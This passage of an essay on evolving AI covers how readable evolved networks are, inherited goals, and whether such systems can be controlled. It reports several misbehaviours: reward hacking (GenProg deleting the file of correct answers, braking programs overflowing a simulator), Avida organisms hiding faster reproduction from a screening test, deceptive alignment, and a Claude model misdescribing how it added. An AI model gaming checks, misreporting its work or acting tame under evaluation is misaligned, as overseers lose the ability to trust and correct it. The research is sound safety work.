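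The physical medium caused the most trouble in this case, and it should cause less in a simulated world. There, one neuron can affect another only through the rules of the program, and the people running it can record every number at every step. But accidental features of the computer can still matter, and then a network's equations alone don't explain what it does. In 2017 Jakob Foerster, then at OpenAI, used evolution strategies to train a network whose equations only multiplied its inputs by constants and added them up. Computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and the training found weights for which this rounding let the network compute functions that the equations ruled out. The network recognised handwritten digits with nearly 97 per cent accuracy, compared with about 92 per cent after ordinary gradient training, which takes no account of the rounding.

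### The bank's algorithm

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of why a missing explanation could matter to the public. A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When investigators submit applications from ten people whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

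Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it reaches its decisions about applicants. An auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who have lived in poor areas if it is instead a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about the applicant, or a Bayesian network, which shows how likely one fact makes another.

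The example is a good argument for requiring banks to use readable algorithms, but it doesn't show that evolution makes algorithms harder to explain, because it doesn't separate the method used to find an algorithm from the form the algorithm takes. Evolution can produce a decision tree, and a short one would be as readable as one produced by any other method. Gradient training usually produces neural networks, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky class as unreadable. To find out whether evolution itself makes explanation harder, researchers would have to compare systems of the same form produced by different methods.

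### Two networks, one skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* and found the evolved networks easier to understand. Those networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors had no set goal, and over time they turned abstract patterns into butterflies, cars and a skull.

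Each image comes from a small neural network that takes each pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect, because a researcher can plot any neuron's output over all the pixels and see everything that neuron does.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient training to make a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, reproduce the skull. The two networks produce images that look identical, but they differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and there are only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the last layer, and the neurons before it form a disorderly patchwork.

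A neuron in the evolved network can get symmetry from a function such as

g(x) = e^(−x²)

which has the same value at x and −x. Whatever later neurons build from g alone will be symmetric too. The trained network instead reached the right colours on each side more or less separately.

Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one idea into several pieces and mixes it with unrelated ideas. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, which they call a unified factored representation. It can also be explained in the sense used here, since someone who has identified the mouth's weight can predict what a new value will do.

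Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. The trained network was also still disordered when the team used a more standard type of neuron, and when they looked for order in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. The finding is fairly solid for these three pictures, but they are weak evidence for claims about AI in general.

For larger models, Kumar and colleagues use behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This would be expected if the model had separate ways of adding for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its outputs alone cannot show whether its internal organisation had improved or it had just had more training on sums involving animals.

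### Evolution or the people choosing

In Picbreeder, people direct evolution by choosing images they like, rather than using a written score. People tend to like symmetry, and they may pick images that look as if they could lead to more interesting ones. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the lack of a fixed goal matters more than whether networks are evolved or trained with gradients.

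*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports what happened when a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, did the choosing. The network behind one resulting skull was less fractured than a gradient-trained one, but no single weight in it controlled a feature as clear as a mouth or an eye. This result comes from only one network, but it suggests that human judgement contributed something the model's choices did not.

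The original comparison also favours Picbreeder because its visitors could settle on whatever their networks happened to draw well, whereas the gradient-trained network had to copy a picture somebody had already picked. A fairer test would let gradient training search for interesting pictures too, but no established method does this.

Researchers have since obtained cleaner structure from gradient training by changing what it rewards. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second, smaller network that tries to compress the patterns inside the first and then reconstruct them. The first network trains to reduce

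L = L(task) + λ · L(reconstruction)

where λ sets how much the reconstruction error counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so training now favours them. With this change, networks that drew the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neurons, though not on every run, and they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on a small network, similar to a language model, that learned division in remainder arithmetic. With the best version of the method, the network could solve problems outside its training set after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 without the method. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that cleanly organised networks also kept more of what they had learned when further training covered only part of a picture. This held only when the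 new pattern suited the network's existing organisation and was not too big a change.

Wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and trained it with gradients. Some of its neurons developed clean, symmetric patterns. The team also got clearer patterns in a trained network by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, cutting its weights from 5,477 to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights scored zero on the team's measure of clean structure, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

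That measure is the share of weights that someone can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. A weight with almost no effect would also count, so the score partly reflects robustness. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, but report that it agrees with what they see in the neurons.

### Charging for connections

If sparse wiring helps, a designer can make evolution favour it. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested this in 2013 on networks that had to detect whether an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns in both its left half and its right half. Selection rewarded only correct answers in one set of runs, and also favoured fewer and shorter connections in the other.

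In 56 per cent of the runs with the connection cost, the final network had separate modules for the left and right halves, compared with none of the runs without it. The networks that evolved under the connection cost also adapted faster when the researchers changed the question, because evolution could alter how the network combined the two answers without changing the modules.

Counting connections shows why a penalty on them has this effect. Eight neurons that all connect to one another need 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 connections. Two separate groups of four need 6 each, plus one to join the groups, for a total of 13. If the groups can solve the problem, the network needs fewer than half as many connections. If the problem does not divide so neatly, the penalty may leave the network tangled or make it worse at the task.

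Modules help an investigator because they provide some of the separation that engineers build in on purpose, though the investigator still has to work out what each module does. A simulated world could encourage modules without using a score by making each connection use some of a creature's energy.

### Programs that people can read

Evolution can also produce something readable from the start if the genome describes a formula or a short program. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson evolved formulas to fit measurements of moving objects such as pendulums. Their program recovered known laws of physics, including expressions for energy that stay constant as a pendulum swings. A physicist can recognise the terms in such a formula and predict how a pendulum with different weights would move.

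Unfortunately, evolved programs tend to swell, for the same reason that Thompson's circuit had so many idle cells. Consider these two formulas:

x² + 3

x² + 3 + (x − x) · (x + 7)

The two expressions give the same answers, because the last term of the second is always zero. But changing the 7 in the second has no effect, so some of its mutated offspring will still give the same answers. If nine tenths of a program were idle, nine out of ten single mutations would miss the part that affects its answers. Over many generations, the useful part can become hard to find among the idle ones.

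Designers usually respond by charging for length:

score = accuracy − c × length

If c is too small, the programs still grow too long. If it is too large, evolution produces short programs that do not solve the problem. Another option is to delete idle parts afterwards. For example, algebra software would simplify the second formula immediately. By Rice's theorem, no method can find every idle part of every program, but most idle parts are not that hard to find.

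When a language model proposes the mutations, the resulting programs often have sensible names and comments. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that Google's engineers preferred to a neural network, partly because they could read and debug the rule. A coding agent's program may be just as readable, but it shows only when the agent calls its language model and which tools it provides. The reasons for most of the agent's decisions are in the model's weights.

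A readable program also has to be short enough for a person to read. Nobody knows how to write general AI as a page of formulas, and people would have to investigate a program of many millions of lines to understand it, even if each line were clear.

### What the ancestors show

If the computer saves a record of an evolved system's ancestors, the record shows when each feature appeared and what came before it, which the finished system alone does not. Kumar and colleagues show that in the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps. A face with eyes and a mouth came later, and the skull after that. This order explains why one set of neurons serves both sides of the skull, since everything added later built on a pattern that was already symmetric. The Avida lineage and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive are records of the same kind.

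Knowing where a trait began may not explain how it works. Investigators found the first ancestor of Thompson's circuit that responded differently to the two tones. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the length of the pulse. Its parent always oscillated at the slower speed. The two genomes differed only in minor ways, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use, and their logic diagrams were identical. The investigators knew which changes had produced the ability but could not say why those changes mattered. However, the wiring of the loops had not changed, which helped them rule out the theory that short signals were circulating in the loops.

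Engineers can keep a similar record of gradient training by saving the weights at intervals. They can also save the examples used at each step and calculate how those examples moved each weight. An evolutionary record contains random mutations that survived, some of them by luck. On the beach, the simulator would have to save the record during the run, because the team cannot replay a run exactly.

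### Tools for gradient-trained models

Researchers developed their best tools for explaining neural networks by studying language models trained with gradient descent. In a common method, they look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as a city or a sum. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes as expected.

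In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such methods to trace how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer roughly while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. This did not match what the researchers had traced, so the model's own account could not replace tracing. The team said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

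Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured representations are partly why these models are so hard to explain. If a model has many separate ways of adding, an investigator who understands one of them cannot predict how the model will handle another kind of sum. An evolved network could have the same fault, particularly if it evolved towards a fixed target.

Most of these tools do not depend on how the weights were produced. They require a network that investigators can freeze, run many times and alter, and an evolved neural network would qualify. Thompson's circuit would not, because its behavior depended partly on things the genome did not describe.

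One practical advantage of language models is that people can often name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, because the model learned from text that people wrote. A creature from a simulated world might have no language and might respond to things that matter only there. Investigators would have to infer what each pattern represented from what the creature sensed and did, as biologists do with animals.

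## What evolved systems come to pursue

Selection depends only on results, and many different goals can lead to the same result. Investigators therefore can't safely assume that a creature always pursues whatever selection rewarded in its ancestors. If they could, they would avoid much of that work.

A goal here means something that a system represents and chooses its actions to bring about. By that standard, the beach creatures probably have no goals. Their networks turn sensor readings directly into action probabilities, with no obvious place to represent food, let alone children.

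A more capable creature might have goals, though not necessarily the expected ones. If food lies only on dry land, one creature might look for food while another just likes dry land and eats whatever it finds there. Both leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favour either. An observer would see no difference between them until food began to grow in the sea.

Even if the two sometimes behave differently, selection may be too weak to matter. Suppose the difference comes up in one life in 10,000, and the creature that likes land then has a tenth fewer children. Its average disadvantage is

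s = 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.00001

As a rule of thumb, chance matters at least as much as selection when s, the relative difference in fitness, is below 1/N, where N is the size of the population. For the 60,000 creatures on the largest beach, 1/N is about 0.000017, so the wrong goal could spread by luck if its fitness disadvantage were smaller than that.

Yudkowsky turned this into an objection to evolving AI. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he wrote that evolutionary programming "does not precisely preserve the optimization target in the generated code". He was thinking of an AI that rewrites itself many times and must keep exactly the same goal each time. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, only 37 per cent of these AIs would still have it after 100 rewrites. Yudkowsky seems right that evolution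 doesn't guarantee this, but "precisely" is a high standard that gradient training doesn't meet either.

### Creatures that inherit their own measure of success

A creature that learns during its life needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. It needs an immediate stand-in for its final number of children, which it would know too late to learn from. In an undirected world, that stand-in has to evolve.

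Ackley and Littman (1991) built an early simulation of this. Their creatures live in a grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a number for how good its situation is, and stays fixed for life. The action network chooses what to do, and changes as the creature learns. If the evaluation rises after an action, the learning rule makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. A creature can therefore inherit an evaluation network that rates being near a predator as good, and learn to approach predators even though they kill it.

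Populations that combined evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They also described an effect they called shielding, in which creatures that inherit good enough actions no longer depend on learning them, so selection on the evaluation network weakens and the network can drift. A network that measures success badly could then have little effect on behavior until some creature lived long enough, or met something new enough, for learning to override its instincts.

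Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which inherited measure would serve a learner best. They tested thousands of reward functions, rules that assign points to a creature's situation. They searched exhaustively instead of evolving the functions, so their results show what ideal selection would favour, which real evolution might miss. Their creatures learned by a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate Q of how much future reward each action *a* will bring in each situation *s*:

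Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + 0.99 · max Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, and the last term is the best estimate in the next situation, s′. The formula does not include fitness, so the creature learns to get reward, and whether this leads to fitness depends on the reward function.

In one experiment, the creature lived for 75,000 steps in a world of 6 by 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept it from being hungry for one step and earned it one point of fitness. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step after a drink. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, this one led to the most fitness:

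| Creature's state | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry creature with this reward function prefers not to be thirsty, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for being thirsty while hungry. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, which is the gap between the first two rows. Some creatures with other reward functions spent far more time free of thirst, but they valued avoiding thirst so much that they did not eat often enough.

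The other experiment put food inside two boxes. To eat, the creature had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched over 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Creatures with this reward function spent half their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

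Someone who observed only the first half of that life would conclude that the creature's goal was to open boxes, and would be more or less right. Real animals have such goals too. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and argue that rewards lie on a continuum from those closely related to evolutionary success to those only distantly related to it.

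### A liking for movement

In both of those experiments, a person defined fitness. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let rewards evolve with no score at all. Their creatures move around a flat, walled world and eat by touching food. A creature with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Apart from a small risk that grows with age, its chance of dying at each step is

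0.01 / (1 + 0.02 · e^(0.2E))

where E is its energy and one piece of food adds 1. With no energy, it has about a one in a hundred chance of dying at every step. With an energy of 40, the chance is about one in 6,000.

Each creature inherits two numbers that define its reward and stay fixed for life:

r = w(food) · n + 0.01 · w(act) · |a|

n is the number of pieces of food the creature has just eaten, and |a| is how hard it is pushing itself along. The weights w(food) and w(act) start out random and mutate at every birth. Movement uses energy, so a sensible creature would have a positive w(food) and a slightly negative w(act), much as animals enjoy eating and dislike fatigue.

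Positive rewards for food did evolve, but the rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other largely positive. The positive group surprised Kanagawa and Doya because a creature rewarded for moving can be too active to forage efficiently. The energy costs they give imply that |a| is typically between 50 and 100, so if the weights for food and movement were equal, one or two steps of movement would bring as much reward as a meal.

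A creature that keeps moving presumably still bumps into enough food to reproduce. When food was scarcer or moved around, creatures evolved smaller rewards for movement. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Rewards for less important foods were also unstable in worlds with nutrient-poor or poisonous items. All this fits the earlier calculation about weak selection, because a goal that makes little difference to survival can evolve into almost anything.

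These experiments are small, and the researchers decided in advance which things a creature could find rewarding. That choice also made the results easy to interpret, since anyone can look up w(act). A large network that evolved its own way of representing success might have no such number.

### High scores that nobody wanted

When people do write a score, selection can also favor systems that score well without doing what those people intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues first released in 2018, collects stories of this from researchers across the field. Four of the best-known cases had quite different causes.

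Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some programs braked so violently that the force became too large a number for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. These programs got nearly perfect scores for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. Fixing the simulator's arithmetic would remove this fault.

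GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, exploited flaws in its tests that a better simulator would not have fixed. *The artificial life lesson*, a blog post about the collection, describes how GenProg had to repair a sorting program whose tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired program returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with the correct output in a file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and got full marks.

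An unexpected solution can also be a good one. Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many different walks, so that it could keep going if a leg broke. They sorted the walks by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that walking with no foot contact at all was impossible. But their algorithm found a walk in which the robot flipped onto its back and moved on its elbows. The researchers had not forbidden this, and a robot with damaged feet might need it.

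The fourth case involved Avida, the world of self-copying programs. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, wanted to study a population in which mutations could not speed up reproduction. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system paused, ran it in a separate test environment, and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. This seemed to work for a while, but then reproduction sped up again. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main world, and the organisms had evolved to respond to the difference by reproducing quickly only outside the test.

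Ofria made the inputs in the two environments match. The organisms then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. A mutant that performs them on half of its runs has a 50% chance of passing a single test, and once it passes, its unmutated descendants do not face the test again.

Ofria removed every mutant that revealed its speed during the test, which left the ones that didn't. No organism knew about the test or wanted to deceive him. This makes the case more worrying for anyone planning to screen evolved AI, because concealment required only a detectable difference between the test and the world, or enough randomness to pass the test occasionally, and no intelligence.

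The collection cannot show how often such cases occur, because people sent in their most striking stories. Similar cases also occur in reinforcement learning. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

### People and contraception

GenProg's empty list got a high score without the program pursuing anything. People are the usual example of a different failure, in which selection works well but produces a mind with other goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that women in more than half of all countries were having fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady. People inherited desires for things like sex and sweet food, which once led fairly reliably to children,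 but most people do not treat spreading their genes as a goal.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this example central to the discussion of AI in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In their terms, a base optimizer is a process that searches for good systems, and a mesa-optimizer is a system found this way that itself searches for plans that serve its own objective. Evolution is a base optimizer, and humans are mesa-optimizers. Gradient training could also be a base optimizer, and if it produced a mesa-optimizer, that system might pursue something other than what the training rewarded.

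They also give a reason to expect the two objectives to differ. A baby that cared only about its genetic fitness would need to have some idea of what genes are and work out how a stubbed toe might affect its number of descendants, whereas a baby that dislikes pain can learn immediately from stubbing its toe. Simple goals about things a creature can sense are easier to encode and quicker to act on, so they tend to evolve first.

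Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might behave as its trainers wanted so that they would not change its real objective, then pursue that objective once they stopped checking. Ofria's organisms did something similar without understanding anything, but a system that understood the test could also adapt to new tests.

### Whether the human case applies

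The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the comparison between evolution and gradient training. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly. It changed genomes, which set up a brain with a learning process and some built-in rewards, and the mind then formed through years of experience. Gradient training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking.

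A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each connection, so it can influence values only indirectly.

Pope also objects to the idea that people learned one goal in their ancestral environment and then carried it into a modern one where it failed. People alive today grew up in the modern world and learned their values from the rewards it offered. Someone who eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more has learned exactly what the brain's reward system reinforced. Pope draws a much less alarming lesson for AI, that a system will learn to do what its developers reward.

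I think this is a good reply to anyone who treats human evolution as a close model of gradient training. It leaves open whether gradient training instils the intended goal, and some experiments suggest that it may not. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not favour either goal, just as selection did not favour the creature that liked food over the one that liked land.

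Pope's reply helps with a system that actually evolved only if the genome specifies the finished mind. A beach creature's genome does, so selection acts on its whole "mind". The same is true of a language model tuned with evolution strategies. These systems have no separate learning process that could form other values, but selection may still produce the wrong goal for the reasons already given.

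His distinction becomes a problem once creatures learn during their lives. Ackley and Littman's creatures, like Kanagawa and Doya's, inherit a measure of success and learn from it. Selection shapes their learned behaviour only through that measure, as it does in people. This is awkward for the evolutionary route to general AI. Its best hope of escaping the slowness of mutation is to evolve creatures that learn well, but the more a creature learns for itself, the less its genome determines what it will want.

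A designer could narrow the gap by writing the reward and letting only the learning rule evolve. The evolution would no longer be undirected, and the designer would have to write a good reward for general AI.

### When survival is the only criterion

An undirected world has no score that its designers could misspecify, but any goals its creatures have will tend to be ones that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

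Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is a reason for alarm. He is mainly concerned with companies and armed forces competing to deploy AI, but his argument also applies to simulated worlds, because natural selection needs only that systems vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, which promote their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Deception can spread in the same way if it helps a system avoid being shut down or replaced.

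A small example shows how selfishness can win even when everyone ends up worse off. Suppose some creatures share food with a random neighbour. Sharing loses the giver 1 unit, but it is worth 3 to the receiver, who is hungrier. If a fraction *p* of the population shares, the average gains are:

sharer: 3p − 1

keeper: 3p

Each creature gains 2 units if they all share and nothing if none do. But a keeper always gains 1 unit more than a sharer, so keepers spread until sharing disappears.

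Nature is not uniformly selfish, because creatures often help relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that helping can spread if

r · b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the other creature gains, and r measures how closely they are related. In the example, r has to be more than one third. Beach creatures start life beside their parents, so neighbours there are often close relatives. This could favour cooperation, although in 1992 another biologist, Peter Taylor, showed that competition between neighbouring relatives can cancel the benefit.

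None of this would make the creatures kind to people. A creature in a simulated world has no human relatives, so r is zero and kin selection would not favor any sacrifice for people. Hendrycks makes a similar point about AI in general, and adds that an AI that cooperates only in return for something might stop once people had nothing it needed.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks treats very different kinds of selection as the same. When people choose which systems to copy, with foresight and for their own purposes, the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Developers and customers may well prefer docile and obedient systems, and competition would then favour those traits.

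Breeding can change temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing parents in each generation almost entirely for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment, reported that 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact after ten generations, and 35 per cent after twenty. The change may have been fast partly because the foxes came from fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades.

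For AI systems that companies select and sell, Boudry and Friederich's reply seems stronger to me than Hendrycks's argument, provided buyers can tell a docile system from one that only appears docile. The reply offers little reassurance about an undirected simulated world, where by definition nobody selects docile parents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own could be a grave danger. Designers of an undirected world deliberately create much the same conditions, though inside a computer they can switch off.

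Designers still have some influence through the rules of the world. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulations, for example, weaker attacks made fighting rarer. But this changed how creatures treated one another, and their world contained no people. Unless designers add something like people, selection cannot act directly on how a creature would treat them. A creature from a peaceful world might be gentle with people, or it might treat them like any other object.

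The most hopeful plan would be to let creatures evolve freely and domesticate them afterwards, but this would depend on breeders being able to tell which ones were dangerous. People could do this with wolves, which also evolved without any human purpose, and they stopped the dangerous ones from breeding. An evolved general AI might understand what its breeders were looking for and act tame to pass their test, as Ofria's organisms passed theirs by reproducing slowly.

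## Arguments for and against relying on evolved AI

Some researchers think people should try to evolve a general AI, despite the danger that it would only act tame. Clune is the best-known advocate of letting an algorithm generate general AI. He objects to calling this an "evolutionary approach" because gradient methods could also run the search, but most of his arguments also apply to simulated evolution.

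### Doing without a theory of intelligence

Nobody can say precisely what intelligence consists of, but natural selection produced it without a definition. Clune doubts that people will ever know how to program a generally intelligent agent directly. Even a good test of intelligence would be little help at the start. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine breeding for intelligence by selecting the bacteria that do best on IQ tests. No bacterium would do better than any other, so selection would have nothing to act on, whereas in a world that rewards survival, even bacteria can improve.

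Clune also expects learned parts to keep replacing hand-made ones, as they did in computer vision. In 2019 he thought his approach was more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, partly because a simple algorithm can use whatever computing power becomes available. He was highly uncertain about this and conceded that hand design needs less computation.

These are good arguments against hand design, but they do not favour evolution over gradient training. Language model developers don't need a theory of intelligence either. They supply text, an error to reduce and a fairly simple network design that repeats many times. Clune allowed for something like this. He wrote that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, that would validate his approach, so his prediction is rather hard to disprove.

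The evolutionary route also needs its own theory of which worlds produce intelligence. Clune admits that he does not know what a world-generating algorithm should optimise for. His most promising idea is to favour worlds that agents from earlier worlds learn to handle faster than agents starting from scratch, but nobody has shown that this would lead to general AI.

### Finding what planned research misses

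Clune argues that inventions often come from seemingly unrelated research. A century ago, rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would have been a poor way to get a microwave oven, because the technology came from radar. He also cites clean energy from nuclear physics, a weaker example because windmills provide clean energy without it. A varied population might likewise keep an odd lineage alive until it proved useful, whereas a planned research programme would have dropped it.

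Such examples are easy to pick afterwards, and nobody keeps a list of the odd ideas that led nowhere. Variety also takes many attempts. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with the help of a language model, needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins. A million attempts would be far less practical if each produced a mind that had to grow up before anyone could judge it.

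### A second history of life

Biologists could learn from simulated evolution even if it never produced general AI. Life on Earth is the only natural example of evolution anyone has studied, and Clune quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark that "we cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second". Simulated worlds might show which conditions intelligence needs and how often it appears when those conditions are present.

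Simulated worlds would also avoid the observation selection effect that makes Earth's history hard to interpret, because researchers could count the runs that fail. Suppose 20 worlds started with brains like a worm's and none produced a brain like a crow's. Researchers could then conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that a world of that design has less than about a 14 per cent chance of success.

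Walsman's team has this sort of use in mind. John describes the hope that evolved creatures could serve as "virtual lab rats" in experiments on intelligent behaviour. Biologists would still have to argue separately that Earth worked like the simulation. This is the most secure argument for doing the research because it does not depend on success, but it gives nobody a reason to rely on what evolves.

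### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that the freedom that makes open-ended search inventive also makes it hard to control. A designer might want a general AI that benefits people, but the simulated world rewards creatures for surviving and reproducing, and the designer is only guessing that this might lead to such an AI. The creatures then acquire desires, such as hunger, that match neither the reward nor the designer's goal. Ordinary training nearly always scores an AI directly on what the designer wants, whereas the designer of an open-ended search is more like someone who regulates an economy in the hope of a particular invention.

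Stricter rules might prevent the invention altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share all their discoveries, including those that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell one another, which hampers progress.

One argument for relying on evolved AI is that it could be good for creatures to outgrow what selection rewarded. People can question the desires that evolution gave them, and much of what they value, such as justice, would disappear if everyone cared only about reproduction. But people judge this outcome by the values they ended up with, and a creature that outgrew its incentives would probably approve of its new values too, whatever they were.

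Dogs and Belyaev's foxes are the main evidence that people can shape creatures after they have evolved. By contrast, Ecoffet and colleagues cite the cane toads that people released in Australia, which did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Nobody could control which toads reproduced, as breeders did with the dogs and foxes. These cases support shaping evolved creatures inside the simulation and count against letting them out early.

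To measure how much control is possible, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a simulated world for a while, saving it, and continuing from that point many times with different random numbers. If the copies turned out alike, designers could hope to predict and steer the result. If the copies diverged widely, a safe outcome in one run would be little evidence that the next would be safe. The paper offers few confident recommendations because the existing evidence does not settle whether such systems are controllable.

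### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research has to come before anyone deploys open-ended AI. They are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, but their definition also covers an evolving world. An observer watches everything a system produces up to time *t* and forms a model M(t) of it. L(M(t), A(t′)) is the error that this model makes in predicting A(t′), the system's product at a later time *t′*. An open-ended system has to meet two conditions:

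- **Novelty.** For every *t′* after *t*, there is a still later time *t\** at which the expected L(M(t), A(t\*)) is greater than the expected L(M(t), A(t′)).
- **Learnability.** For any times *t* < *t′* < *t\**, the expected L(M(t′), A(t\*)) is less than the expected L(M(t), A(t\*)).

An observer who stops watching will eventually face products that are harder to predict, while one who keeps watching predicts better. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety check can go out of date, because a product at time *t′* may have an expected harm below the agreed limit while a later product exceeds it.

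Novelty alone does not make a system harmful. A program that composed ever stranger music could meet both conditions without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that the definition alone does not support their conclusion about alignment. The worry applies mainly to systems that keep changing after release, not to a creature with frozen weights.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two always makes the third worse. They do not prove this, and a better sandbox would seem to improve safety without much reducing speed or novelty. Their example, OpenClaw, supports a weaker claim, that developers in a hurry neglect safety. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can extend with add-on skills. Within 60 days of its launch, its community had shared more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry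 that held them.

Some researchers expect populations of agents to settle into cooperation without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last over a long run, and that groups can make failures worse. Some critics fear that caution would slow useful work, but Sheth and colleagues say they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This is milder than their opening call to address the risks before "further development".

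### A capable system before anyone notices

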